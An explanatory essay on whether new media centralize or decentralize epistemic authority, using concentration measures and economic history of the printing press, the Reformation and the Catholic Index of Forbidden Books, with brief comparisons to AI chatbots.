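# Do New Information Technologies Centralize or Decentralize Epistemic Authority?

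## What it means to centralize or decentralize epistemic authority

A person, institution or system has epistemic authority when others accept what it says as a reason to believe something. Family doctors and encyclopedias both have it. People can check only a small part of what they believe, so they rely on others for most of it, and a technology that changes which sources reach them can change what whole populations believe. A medium centralizes epistemic authority if it reduces the number of independent sources that determine what people believe, and decentralizes it if it increases that number.

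People tend to remember that the printing press broke a monopoly on belief and that radio created one, and forecasters now cite both as precedents for artificial intelligence. John Burn-Murdoch, in a Financial Times column quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups print with TikTok as media that let more people publish and amplify radical voices. He puts radio and television in the opposite group because they cost so much to enter, and he thinks AI chatbots probably belong with them. The writer Dan Williams, quoted at length in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), calls chatbots "technocratising", meaning that they shift influence over public opinion toward credentialed experts. Promoters of AI prefer to cite the printing press, and the book historian Sonja Drimmer complains in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025) that her title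 has become their catchphrase. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken experts because a layperson can now easily check what an expert claims.

Some of this disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Burn-Murdoch mostly counts who gets to speak, while Page asks whom listeners defer to. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, asks whether a medium pulls a population's sense of reality together ("converging") or apart ("diverging"). By that test, print diverges, American network television converges, and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in ordinary language) seem to converge. A forecast that AI will centralize authority could easily be right by one of these tests and wrong by another.

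### Authority, and some things that resemble it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a demanding account of what it is to treat someone as an authority. She models it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, as she explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). Her central condition is pre-emption: the fact that the authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the matter, rather than adding to them. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of that name, describes a second condition, content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. A driver who turns left because the satnav shows a left turn, and would have turned right if it had shown a right, meets both conditions. Zagzebski counts GPS systems and thermometers as authorities, along with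 religious communities, so a machine can have this kind of authority whether or not it has anything like a mind.

Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that discarding all of one's own reasons leads to trouble, as it probably would for the driver who remembers that the bridge is closed. The history of media needs only the weaker relation, in which a source has authority over a reader if it influences what she believes, whether it replaces her other reasons or adds to them. Zagzebski also mainly asks when people *should* defer, while a historian of media needs to know whom they did defer to, whether or not they should have.

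That makes it easier to distinguish epistemic authority from political power. Authority in Raz's sense gives people reasons to act, and a tax office can make a citizen pay without changing the citizen's beliefs. A censor can remove books from shops without changing readers' views, and can even raise the banned author's standing.

Popularity is also different from epistemic authority. In the mid-1960s, according to a history of television news that Matthews quotes, 90 percent of the American televisions in use at the dinner hour were showing one of three network newscasts. That figure makes wide influence plausible, but it does not establish how much viewers believed. Matthews similarly concedes that people who ask a chatbot a question do not necessarily defer to the answer, though he expects the answers to push them, on average, toward a particular view of the world.

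Having epistemic authority does not make someone right. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the French scientist Didier Raoult won worldwide fame by declaring that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cured the disease. Page recounts that his first study did not assign treatment at random and excluded several treated patients with poor outcomes from the final analysis. The second described 80 treated patients and had no control group. A journal later retracted the first paper. Raoult still had a great deal of epistemic authority, partly because it was hard for people outside his field to check his claims.

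### Four things that can move separately

The word "centralize" conflates four questions. The first is who can publish, which depends largely on the cost of producing and publishing a claim. The second is who controls distribution, since gatekeepers such as censors, editors, licensing offices and ranking systems may stand between the publisher and the audience. The third is whom people believe, which is epistemic authority proper. The fourth is how similar people's beliefs are, and people can agree on a factual error as well as on the truth.

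Suppose a town with one licensed printer lifts the restriction, and nine more printers open, but all ten print the same official text. Ten times as many people can now publish. Distribution is also less centralized, because a customer turned away by one shop can go to another. Someone who counted presses would call this decentralization. But everything the townspeople read still comes from one source, and if the cheap copies displace sermons and rumors that used to differ from street to street, their beliefs will grow more alike. Drimmer makes a related point about the real press, that it produced more printed text at a lower price, but that showing it "democratized knowledge" requires saying much more about who could read, what the pages contained and how they reached people.

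When a single search engine leads to a million sites, publishing is very open, but one company controls distribution. Whom people believe depends on how they use the engine. If they accept whatever comes up first, much of the authority lies with the ranking, but very little does if they use the engine to find a clinic they already trust. How similar their beliefs are depends on another design choice, whether everyone gets the same results. Beliefs can diverge even when control over distribution is highly concentrated. Matthews points out that the same social media companies can show neighbors contradictory versions of reality.

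### Counting sources

For comparisons between periods it helps to have a number. The usual one comes from political science, where Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera published it in 1979 as a measure of how fragmented a party system is. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* gives the idea: a score of 4.14 means that the system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 parties of equal size. Applied to media, the effective number of sources is

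N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one source's share of the audience. The sum of squares has a simple meaning. Pick two members of the audience at random, and it is the chance that both use the same source. With three sources at 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and N is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. There are three sources, but the audience is as concentrated as if it had split evenly among 2.6 of them. With a hundred equal sources the sum is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and N is 100.

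N can therefore be small even when there are many sources. If one of the million sites draws half of all readers and the other 999,999 share the rest equally, N is about 4.

The measure has limitations, some of which matter a lot for the history that follows. Very different audiences can have the same score. Three equal sources give an N of 3, but so does one source with 57 percent of the audience and 22 others with just under 2 percent each, which most people would describe as one dominant voice and a fringe. Squaring the shares is also a choice, and other exponents can give different scores. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, calls the exponent a "viewpoint parameter" because it sets how much weight rare items get. At the extremes, the 50-30-20 audience scores 3 if every source counts equally, however small, and 2 if only the largest source counts.

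The ten printers expose a worse problem. The formula gives them a score of 10. Ecologists have the same trouble with species, and Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, remark that non-specialists are amazed to hear that six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to give each pair of species a similarity score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), and to multiply each pair's shares by it before adding up:

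N = 1 / Σ sᵢ Zᵢⱼ sⱼ

where Z is the similarity and the sum runs over every pair, including each source with itself. For ten equal printers with nothing in common this gives 10 again. For ten identical texts it gives 1. If any two of the texts are 90 percent similar the answer is 1.1, and even at 50 percent it is only 1.8. So a moderate amount of copying wipes out most of the apparent variety. The catch is that somebody has to supply the similarity scores. That is easy for reprints and much harder for two newspapers that reword the same government briefing.

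Measured concentration also depends on which shares are used. *Media Power* (Prat 2015) first reports market concentration in American media, using the sum of squared shares on a scale up to 10,000. Radio scored 545, television stations 253 and daily newspapers 191, all well below the 1,500 under which the US Department of Justice then treated an industry as unconcentrated. These scores correspond to effective numbers of about 18, 40 and 52 sources. But they cover each platform's market separately, and Prat wanted to know where each voter got political news. He therefore divided each voter's attention equally among the sources she followed, so that each of five sources got a fifth, and averaged each source's share over all voters. By this measure, a few conglomerates that owned television channels held large shares, because many voters followed hardly anything else.

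Prat then asked how much those owners could do with that attention. In one version of the calculation, News Corp, the owner of Fox, could have overturned a 22-point gap between two presidential candidates. This is an upper bound, which assumes that the owner cares only about the election result and that voters never abandon a source that turns biased. When Prat used estimates of how far Fox News had actually moved votes, the result was a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election. The two results differ roughly because having people's attention is not enough to make them believe you. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, later applied the approach to 36 countries and again found media power highly concentrated, with television companies ranking highest.

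### Telling the medium from the place

Even a perfect count would not show what a medium had caused. Early printers went where they could find merchants, scholars and customers with money, and such towns might have become argumentative even without a press. Simply comparing towns with and without presses therefore mixes up the effect of the press with the effects of whatever attracted it.

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to the outcome changes who is exposed to the medium. Terrain can do this for broadcasting. Some pairs of villages are the same distance from a transmitter and alike in income, religion and past voting, but one village has a clear line to the mast and the other lies behind a hill. If the two groups of villages later come to differ in their beliefs, the broadcasts are the most likely cause, because politics did not determine where the hills are. A printer's death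 can do the same for print, since it disrupts the local trade at a time nobody chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a party is 12 points higher in places with many radios than in places with few, but only 4 points higher in villages with a clear signal than in those behind hills. Then most of the 12-point gap probably comes from other differences between places that buy many radios and places that buy few, rather than from the broadcasts.

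The method assumes that the hill affects villages only through the radio signal, which nobody can fully prove, since hills also slow road travel and newspaper delivery. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the villages voted alike before the transmitter went up. The method also measures only how extra exposure affected one village relative to another in the same country. If the broadcasts also changed the national parties, or put newspapers that both villages read out of business, those effects would reach both villages equally and drop out of the comparison. The comparison can therefore provide good evidence that radio influenced its listeners without showing how many independent voices the country ended up with.

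### Ten years or two hundred

Studies of this kind usually cover a few years or decades, and the answer can depend on how much time has passed since the medium arrived. After ten years, the most visible change is usually in costs. Something that was expensive to copy or send has become cheap, or a new and costly bottleneck has appeared. It takes longer for governments to write licensing rules, firms to merge, readers to learn what to distrust, and writers to discover what the medium is good for. Jeff Jarvis told the World Economic Forum (2024) that the essay and the modern novel appeared in print only around 1600, about a century and a half after Gutenberg.

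The slow effects can differ in direction from the fast ones, and from each other. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* quotes the historian James Simpson, who holds that printing also made possible "a much tighter, centralized surveillance of written production". Matthews, drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, argues that the Catholic Church could eventually match the Lutherans' printing capacity but could not undo the effects of letting readers compare contradictory texts. If both are right, authorities regained control over distribution but not over belief.

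A longer view is not necessarily better, though, because so much else happens over two centuries, including wars, trade and schooling, that each passing decade makes it harder to attribute any outcome to the press. Language models have been in wide public use for only about four years, so their long-term effects can't be observed yet. At the same stage, European printing had barely spread beyond Mainz.

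Drimmer mentions woodblock printing in eighth-century Asia. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450 and finished his Bible around 1455. Johann Carolus started a printed weekly newspaper in Strasbourg in 1605. The Times of London began using a steam-powered press in 1814, and telegraph lines began to carry news in the 1840s. Regular radio broadcasting dates from about 1920, and television reached most American homes during the 1950s. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989; Google followed in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. OpenAI released ChatGPT publicly in November 2022, and the company now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Kotran (2026) in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*.

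## Cheap copying, competing printers and the Reformation

European printing was more than sixty years old when Martin Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, challenged the Catholic Church in 1517 over its sale of indulgences, certificates that promised a reduced punishment for sins. For most of those years the Church had been one of the printers' biggest customers. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) recounts that it ordered papal bulls, works of popular piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks and the indulgences themselves, and that many monasteries took in printers. So printing did not inherently favor dissenters. If it helped them break the Church's hold on belief, the reasons must lie in the economics of the trade and in who could stop the printers.

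### The price of a book

A scribe takes as long to make the second copy of a book as the first, whereas a printer does much of the work before the first copy, setting every page in metal type. Each extra copy then costs little more than the paper and the labor of working the press. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins a section to set and print a translation of Plato's dialogues, and produced 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin a section for a single copy. *Historic trends in book production*, by AI Impacts, takes these prices from Eisenstein. At these prices, printing cut the cost of a copy by a factor of 341.

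Book buyers saved less than that, since they also paid for transport, unsold stock and the printer's profit. Rubin puts the fall in book prices at around 85 percent and attributes part of it to cheaper paper and oil-based ink. A figure of about 67 percent also circulates. The two figures can both be right if they refer to different dates. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, collected book prices from the 1460s to the early 1600s and found that they fell by 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, prices would have fallen 67 percent after about 45 years, soon after 1500, and 85 percent after about 78 years, around 1540. Some of the fall came from people buying plainer books. After adjusting for content and format, Dittmar finds a fall of 1.7 percent a year, at which rate an 85 percent fall takes about 110 years.

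Early changes in book prices are less certain. Dutch book prices fell by roughly 80 percent, but AI Impacts dates the low point to 1550 in one place and to 1485 in another. If the earlier date is right, most of the fall came within a generation. The main series for England has only 32 price quotations from before 1450, so nobody knows very precisely what books cost there before printing.

Dittmar also remarks that a book frequently cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's wages by the mid-1500s. These can't be the same sort of book, because a fall of 2.4 percent a year cuts a price only about ninefold over ninety years, while going from a year's pay to a day's is a two- or three-hundredfold drop. Presumably the cheap end of the market had filled up with much smaller publications, including the pamphlet, usually about eight pages long, which became the reformers' main weapon.

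### From one print shop to the next

Low prices would have helped Luther little if a single guild or licensing office had controlled the presses. In a 2019 article for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold describe printing as a lightly regulated trade outside the guild system, run by profit-seeking firms with large fixed costs to recover. Moving books between cities was so expensive that each city was largely its own market, often with only one printer. When another firm opened, book prices in that city fell by 25 percent. Printers who could no longer earn much on a standard book then had a reason to offer something their competitors did not, such as a scandalous pamphlet.

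Transport costs also meant that texts spread by reprinting. Instead of waiting for a shipment of pamphlets, a printer in the next city got one copy and set it again, and without copyright law owed the first printer nothing. Luther at first circulated his theses against indulgences privately, but printed editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel. Between 1517 and 1520, his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies, or about 10,000 each. If print runs were near 500, which AI Impacts gives as the estimated average around the year 1500, each title went through about twenty printings on average, though popular pamphlets may well have had longer runs.

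Reprinting made a censor's job much harder. An official could seize copies of a book or close a print shop in Leipzig, but printers in Nuremberg and Basel, which answered to different governments, could keep reprinting it. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of the German-speaking lands, consisted of principalities and self-governing cities, and the emperor could do little in most of them without local help. Luther's own prince, Frederick the Wise of Saxony, refused to send him to Rome, although Frederick seems to have remained a pious Catholic. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) dates the first coherent Catholic strategy to the Council of Trent, which opened in 1545. Until then, Catholic authors published much of their propaganda in Latin, which few townspeople could understand. The papal Index of Forbidden Books came after the council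 opened.

A century before Luther, the Prague preacher Jan Hus had made many of the same complaints. He attacked indulgences and the sins of the clergy, and he wanted to return to the Bible. The Church burned him at the stake in 1415. His movement spread across Bohemia, in the modern Czech Republic, but the emperor and the pope used force to keep it from going further. Hus's followers had only scribes and preachers to spread his ideas, but his case and Luther's differed in too many other ways to show that the press explains the whole difference in outcome. Luther had Frederick's protection, for example, and the Ottoman army was threatening Vienna and diverting the Habsburg emperor's resources. Becker and colleagues summarize work by the economist Murat Iyigun, who found that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by 25 percent. Hus's career is better evidence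 that many people already wanted reform before anyone in Europe could print a call for it, though the press may have strengthened that demand.

### Cities with and without a press

Rubin compared 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. By 1600, 30 percent of the cities with a press were Protestant, against 35 percent of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if printing helped the Reformation. But printers had favored large cities, university towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was often strong. Rubin therefore controlled for population, self-government, trade links, the presence of a bishop or university, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a parallel reform. With these controls, cities with a press were more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 1600, but the gap for 1530 was practically zero. The 1530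 result is hard to explain, because pamphlets should have mattered most at the beginning.

Rubin suspected that literacy before printing, which he could not measure, was hiding the effect. Many of the people who could read were churchmen, and a town full of churchmen would both attract a printer and resist Luther. He therefore needed an instrument, a variable that affected a city's chance of having a press but had no other connection with its religion, and he chose distance from Mainz. Printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles because only a small group knew the alloy used to cast type, and the first printers elsewhere were Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners.

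Rubin first uses each city's distance to Mainz and its other characteristics to predict how likely it was to have a press by 1500. He then relates the cities' religion to that predicted likelihood instead of to whether they actually had a press. If a town acquired a press because it had unusually many readers, those extra readers do not raise its predicted likelihood, because distance cannot predict them. The table gives the resulting gaps between cities with and without an early press, in percentage points.

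| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with controls only | 0.1 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Gap using distance from Mainz | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| Standard error of the Mainz estimate | 9.6 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Cities in the comparison | 200 | 361 | 316 |

The number of cities is well below 756 because whole countries such as Spain and Italy stayed Catholic and so offer nothing to compare. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives the result only for 1600, when cities that had a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant.

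These effects are enormous, and they depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz influenced a city's religion only through the city's press. The archbishop of Mainz was one of the princes who elected the emperor, so being near him could have mattered in itself. Rubin found that, after controlling for a city's other characteristics, distance from Mainz did not predict whether it had self-government, a bishop, access to water or membership of the Hanseatic trading league, or how much it grew in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. (Dittmar, with a different sample, had found a link to sixteenth-century growth.) These checks are reassuring, but they cover only what can be measured from surviving records.

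Neighboring presses are probably a bigger worry. A town close to Mainz was surrounded by other towns with printers, so it could get pamphlets more easily than a remote town could, even without its own press. Rubin's calculation would count that advantage as an effect of the town's own press, making the effect look too large. When he counted any press within 10 or 20 miles instead, the results were broadly similar, although distance from Mainz was a weaker predictor. The results also depend somewhat on the statistical model. With one common alternative they were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was negative but not distinguishable from zero.

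Even if the assumption holds, the estimates, including the 52 points, mainly describe smaller towns, where distance was more likely to determine whether a town got a press. Cologne, the largest German-speaking city, would have had one wherever Gutenberg lived. Overall, there is decent evidence that an early press helped the Reformation, but much weaker evidence about how much.

The gap shrinks from 52 points to 29 over seventy years, probably because the other cities caught up rather than because the effect of print wore off. About a third of German-speaking cities were Protestant in 1530 and 71 percent in 1600, and many cities without a press in 1500 acquired one later. A simple count also shows the gap narrowing. Of the German-speaking cities that produced religious pamphlets before 1530, 43 percent were Protestant by that year, against 30 percent of those that produced none. For the last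 decades of the century, the figures are 72 and 71 percent. Early access to a press seems to have given a city a head start, while politics had more to do with whether the change lasted. Several Austrian cities, for instance, adopted the Reformation by 1560 and were Catholic again by the end of the century.

The gap may not have shrunk at all, however. It grows over the century when the estimates use controls but no instrument. The margin of error on the instrumented estimate for 1600 runs from about 1 point to 56, which overlaps heavily with the range for 1530.

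### One printer or several

Rubin's comparison treats a city with one printer the same as a city with five. Dittmar and Seabold argue that this misses much of what mattered, because a monopolist uses a press differently from printers who compete. To measure what printers published, they used sixteenth-century book titles, which summarized the book and were often longer than a 140-character tweet. They classified titles as more Protestant or more Catholic from their wording, using methods that researchers apply to social media posts. An earlier version of their study, which Becker and colleagues describe, drew on thousands of books and pamphlets from 191 German-speaking cities between 1454 and 1600.

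Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther's challenge. Those cities were also more likely to adopt new laws committing them to public education and social welfare. But printers may have moved to towns that were already restless, so competition between printers may not explain these differences.

Nobody chose when printers died, so their deaths provide a way to test the effects of competition. Dittmar's earlier solo paper, *New media, competition and growth*, followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities. When an owner-manager died prematurely, his firm's output dropped sharply, but new firms entered the city's market, and competition rose and stayed higher. The established printer had apparently been keeping them out. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), a news report on Dittmar and Seabold's joint work,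 also describes competition breaking out after a print shop's owner died. The two economists found that changes in competition drove the spread of radical ideas even when they accounted for chance events that had changed the local trade.

The argument would fail if whatever killed the printers also unsettled people's faith, as a plague might. It is still stronger than a comparison of cities with and without presses, because it is based on what happened in places that already had the technology. In the earlier version, competition mattered most in cities under a prince and less in self-governing ones, where ideas presumably already moved more freely. A prince can pressure a single printer who depends on official orders more easily than four who compete for customers, since any of the four can gain by printing what the others are afraid to print.

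### Two books on one desk

Eisenstein also argued that print made it easier for scholars to compare texts. A scholar who read a manuscript at one monastery, and another elsewhere some months later, had to rely on notes and memory to compare them. Once both texts were in print, the same scholar could lay them side by side and see where two revered authorities contradicted each other, or where a Church teaching conflicted with the passage of scripture that was supposed to support it. Readers could discover this without a dissenting author to point it out, even if every book in front of them was orthodox. If Eisenstein is right, the Church undermined its own authority each time it paid for a good edition. The argument depends on printed copies being reliable enough to compare, which the historian Adrian Johns disputes.

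According to Dittmar, Eisenstein thought that comparing and recombining ideas was especially important for science, and Dittmar's evidence from Italian universities fits that view. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker, and afterward about twice as much. Professors of subjects such as anatomy and astronomy got the largest raises, and universities shifted their teaching toward these subjects. These changes began before the Reformation and also happened in regions that stayed Catholic, so Protestantism can't have caused them.

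But the finding does not prove Eisenstein's mechanism. Cheaper books also gave authors a larger market and let scholars become famous far from home, and either could have raised salaries without anyone comparing texts. The finding also complicates the idea that print simply took authority away from the few, because print seems to have raised the standing of a small group of experts at about the same time as it weakened the clergy. In Dittmar's view, competition between printers does not explain the experts' rise. University towns tended to have several printers anyway, and the gains in science came mostly in cities that would have adopted printing early regardless of their location.

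### Preachers, princes and councils

Historians have long objected to the theory that print caused the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin celebrated the press in *The Coming of the Book*, but dismissed "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". They described how the reformers used it to run the first propaganda campaign in print, but did not think it had caused the movement. The career of Jan Hus is good evidence for their view.

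Robert Scribner objects that most people in the early sixteenth century could not read and met the new ideas by hearing them, above all from the pulpit. Rubin himself describes the Reformation as usually the work of a small group of learned priests and scholars in each city, most of whom held Church posts and could speak directly to a congregation. The usual reply is that preachers read too, so one cheap copy could reach several hundred people on a Sunday. Authors also wrote pamphlets to be read aloud, woodcuts conveyed the insults to people who could not read, and pedlars recited the titles of broadsheets to draw a crowd.

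That reply works fairly well, but it leaves epistemic authority with the preacher. If a weaver in Strasbourg became a Protestant because he trusted his preacher, the press affected him by changing what the preacher believed. Preachers could also encounter new ideas in other ways. The sociologists Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff, whose study Becker and colleagues summarize, counted the students each town had sent to different universities. Towns with more students at Wittenberg or Basel between 1517 and 1522 were much more likely to adopt the Reformation, while ties to the orthodox universities of Cologne and Louvain cut the odds by 41 percent. Some of those students no doubt brought pamphlets home, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from print and how much from friendship.

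A city became Protestant when its council or prince changed the form of worship, and princes sometimes established or rejected the new church against their subjects' wishes. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the councils themselves brought in sympathetic preachers. Rulers had many motives besides theology. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes a bargain in which the Church had given rulers legitimacy in exchange for control over resources. Once a rival church could also offer legitimacy, rulers could demand better terms, and resources moved on a massive scale from religious to secular uses. Converting was also risky under a Catholic emperor, but less so when neighboring princes had converted too. In an earlier study, Cantoni found that a prince was 17 percentage points more likely to convert after a typical increase in the share of neighboring princes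 who had already done so.

A large printing industry was not enough to make a city Protestant. In the 1480s Cologne's printers produced 441 editions, more than those of any other German-speaking city, and in the 1490s only Leipzig produced more. But Cologne had an archbishop and an orthodox university, and it rejected the Reformation. Leipzig, which was under a prince, had printed over a thousand editions in the last decade or so of the fifteenth century, and it was also still Catholic in 1530.

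The historian Bernd Moeller's slogan, "No printing, no Reformation", therefore goes further than the evidence. The evidence is consistent with a narrower claim, that where political power was already divided and several printers needed customers, cheap reprinting allowed a movement with existing support to spread faster than its opponents could organize. Rubin's results support the claim that print gave the movement an early advantage. Dittmar and Seabold's suggest that this advantage depended on how the printing trade was organized as well as on the press itself. Neither study can show whether Luther would have failed without print, since both compare cities within a Europe that already had it.

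Print did more to multiply religious authorities across Germany than within any one town. By 1600, 71 percent of the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data were Protestant and 29 percent were Catholic. If each side counts as one source, the effective number of sources across those cities was 1/(0.71² + 0.29²), or 1.7, up from 1 before Luther. This understates the change, because Protestants soon split into rival churches. But rulers generally responded to those splits by imposing a single official church on their territory, so a family that stayed in one town might hear only one set of doctrines from the pulpit in 1600, as its ancestors had in 1500. Catholics were also learning to use print. Catholic Ingolstadt was the leading producer of religious pamphlets between 1560 and 1600 in the Bavarian State Library's collection, though that collection may favor Bavarian towns.

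## How churches and states regained control of print

Luther's opponents could not stop his pamphlets, because printers in cities they did not govern kept reprinting them. On their own territory, church and state officials had more options, and over the next century they learned to combine them. They could publish a list of banned books, so that printers, booksellers and customs officers knew what to refuse. They could require a license before publication, which made an unlicensed printer guilty whatever his book contained. They could grant a favored printer a privilege, the sole right to print a profitable text such as the Bible, which he could lose if he misbehaved. They could also give a company of printers a monopoly on the whole trade in return for policing it. Such a company had good reason to hunt for illegal presses, because they took its members' customers.

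### The Index of Forbidden Books

In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV authorized the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Early orders mostly dealt with particular books, authors or towns. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) dates the first formal index, a systematic list of forbidden works, to 1544, when the University of Paris issued one. Louvain, Venice and the Portuguese and Spanish inquisitions followed within seven years. Pope Paul IV's Roman Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly, and a papal commission issued a revised version in 1564.

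The 1564 Index had three parts, as Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) explain in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. The first named heretics and banned everything they had written or ever would write. The second listed individual books by authors who still belonged to the Church, and the third dealt with anonymous works. Banning authors by name saved a lot of work, because a customs officer could enforce the rule without understanding theology. The Inquisition could excommunicate people who kept banned books and confiscate their property. In Venice, officials inspected the customs house, shops and warehouses, fined the owners of forbidden books and burned the stock.

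The Church also offered rewards. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who was licensed to print approved texts and published more than forty editions of a single prayer book.

Rome considered the Index binding on all Catholics, but enforcing it required a ruler's support. Bavaria, Portugal and the southern Low Countries adopted it. France and most of Germany did not, and Spain kept its own list. In Protestant countries the Index could advertise the books it banned. Librarians in Oxford used it as a guide to the best Protestant scholarship, according to The New York Review of Books.

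### What happened to the listed authors

Becker and his co-authors digitized the lists, identified 2,118 condemned authors, and looked for them in a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe between the 1450s and 1650. For each local index, they compared the printing of listed and unlisted authors in cities within 500 kilometers of the issuing town, before and after the ban. They included unlisted authors because most writers eventually go out of fashion, which could by itself explain a fall in printing after 1544. The two groups had followed similar trends in the decades before each ban, with a slight exception for Rome.

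Before the Paris index, printers in a given city had a 2.3 percent chance of publishing a soon-to-be-listed author in a given decade. The ban cut this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The table gives the chance before the ban and the fall in percentage points for four of the indexes.

| Index | Chance before the ban (%) | Fall, all cities | Fall within 250 km | Fall beyond 250 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
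| Paris, 1544 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Three of the four bans had more effect near the issuing town, though most of the differences between near and far are not statistically significant. Political borders may have mattered more than distance. After the Munich index of 1582, the chance of publication fell by 1.2 percentage points inside Bavaria and by only 0.2 outside it. The Spanish and Portuguese lists had little measurable effect, probably because printers there had long known it was risky to publish such authors (the Spanish Inquisition dated from 1478).

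Becker and colleagues also analyzed Protestant reformers separately from other listed authors. The early lists reduced the printing of both groups. The later Italian lists, from Rome and Parma, had no further effect on the printing of the Protestants but reduced that of the others, mainly dissenters within the Catholic world. By then the Church had little hope of silencing Lutherans in Saxony, but it could still narrow what Catholics argued about among themselves.

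These figures count editions, and an edition that disappeared from one city may have reappeared in another. Historians have long said that the Paris index drove business to Lyon, where the Paris university's theologians could not enforce it. After 1564, the average edition of Luther came from a press about 75 kilometers farther north than before. Such a shift makes a ban look effective near the town that issued it, even if a determined reader there could still buy the book from a smuggler.

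Notable people may also have moved to cities that printed forbidden books. The same authors took 3,670 people born before 1650 from a German biographical dictionary and used each person's place of death as their last place of work. Cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more of these people, even after accounting for how much the cities printed overall. In the 129 cities with population figures, 100 extra forbidden editions in a decade were associated with about 0.19 more notable immigrants, compared with an average of 0.34 per city. The link appears among Catholic cities, where printing a banned author was an act of defiance, but not among Protestant ones.

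*The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022), a later summary, says that censorship "encouraged creative people to move". The evidence is a correlation, which does not establish that causal claim. A tolerant city council would have attracted both scholars and daring printers, and a famous theologian who settled in a town would have brought its printers work.

### Italian scholars and safe subjects

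A ban can also discourage people from writing new books. Copernicus's astronomy pleased Pope Clement VII in 1533, and senior clerics urged Copernicus to publish it, but by 1616 the Church had declared it heretical. A talented young Italian could see this and choose another subject. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the next generation, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it.

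To estimate how much this mattered, Blasutto and de la Croix collected data on 2,944 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They checked each name against the Index and counted the person's publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. The median scholar active in 1470–1539 has 93 publications, compared with 27 for 1680–1749. For Europe as a whole, the median barely changed, from 53 to 51. Over the same period, the share of Italian scholars with a censored work fell from 11 to 5 percent. The censored scholars were more prominent than their colleagues, with a median publication count about 13 times as high at first and about six times as high by the end.

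Those are the observed facts, and they have more than one explanation. The best scholars may have turned to safe subjects, or the censors may have changed whom they pursued. (Some of the early gap may also be posthumous fame, since publishers have kept reprinting Galileo.) To go further, the two economists built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the last. Books either conform to Church teaching or do not, and printers choose whichever kind promises more. If m is the share of authors who do not conform, and censors remove a fraction β of their books, the share in the next generation is

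m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

The squares appear because a large share both reflects books good enough to attract printers and means that the next generation reads more of them. The share therefore tends to keep rising or keep falling. Without censorship, nonconforming authors gradually take over once their share passes 50 percent. Censorship raises this threshold to 1/(2 − β). Blasutto and de la Croix estimate β at 18 percent, which puts the threshold at about 55 percent.

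They estimate that 52 percent of Italian authors were nonconforming in 1470–1539, which falls between the two tipping points. In the model, censorship reduces that share to 29 percent by 1680–1749, whereas without censorship it would have risen to 62 percent. Because the starting share was between the tipping points, removing fewer than one nonconforming book in five could have such a large effect. The result is also fragile for this reason, and the same censorship would have failed at a starting share of 56 percent. Even rounding changes the outcome. Starting at exactly 52 percent gives 32 percent after three generations, while starting at 51.5 percent gives the published 29.

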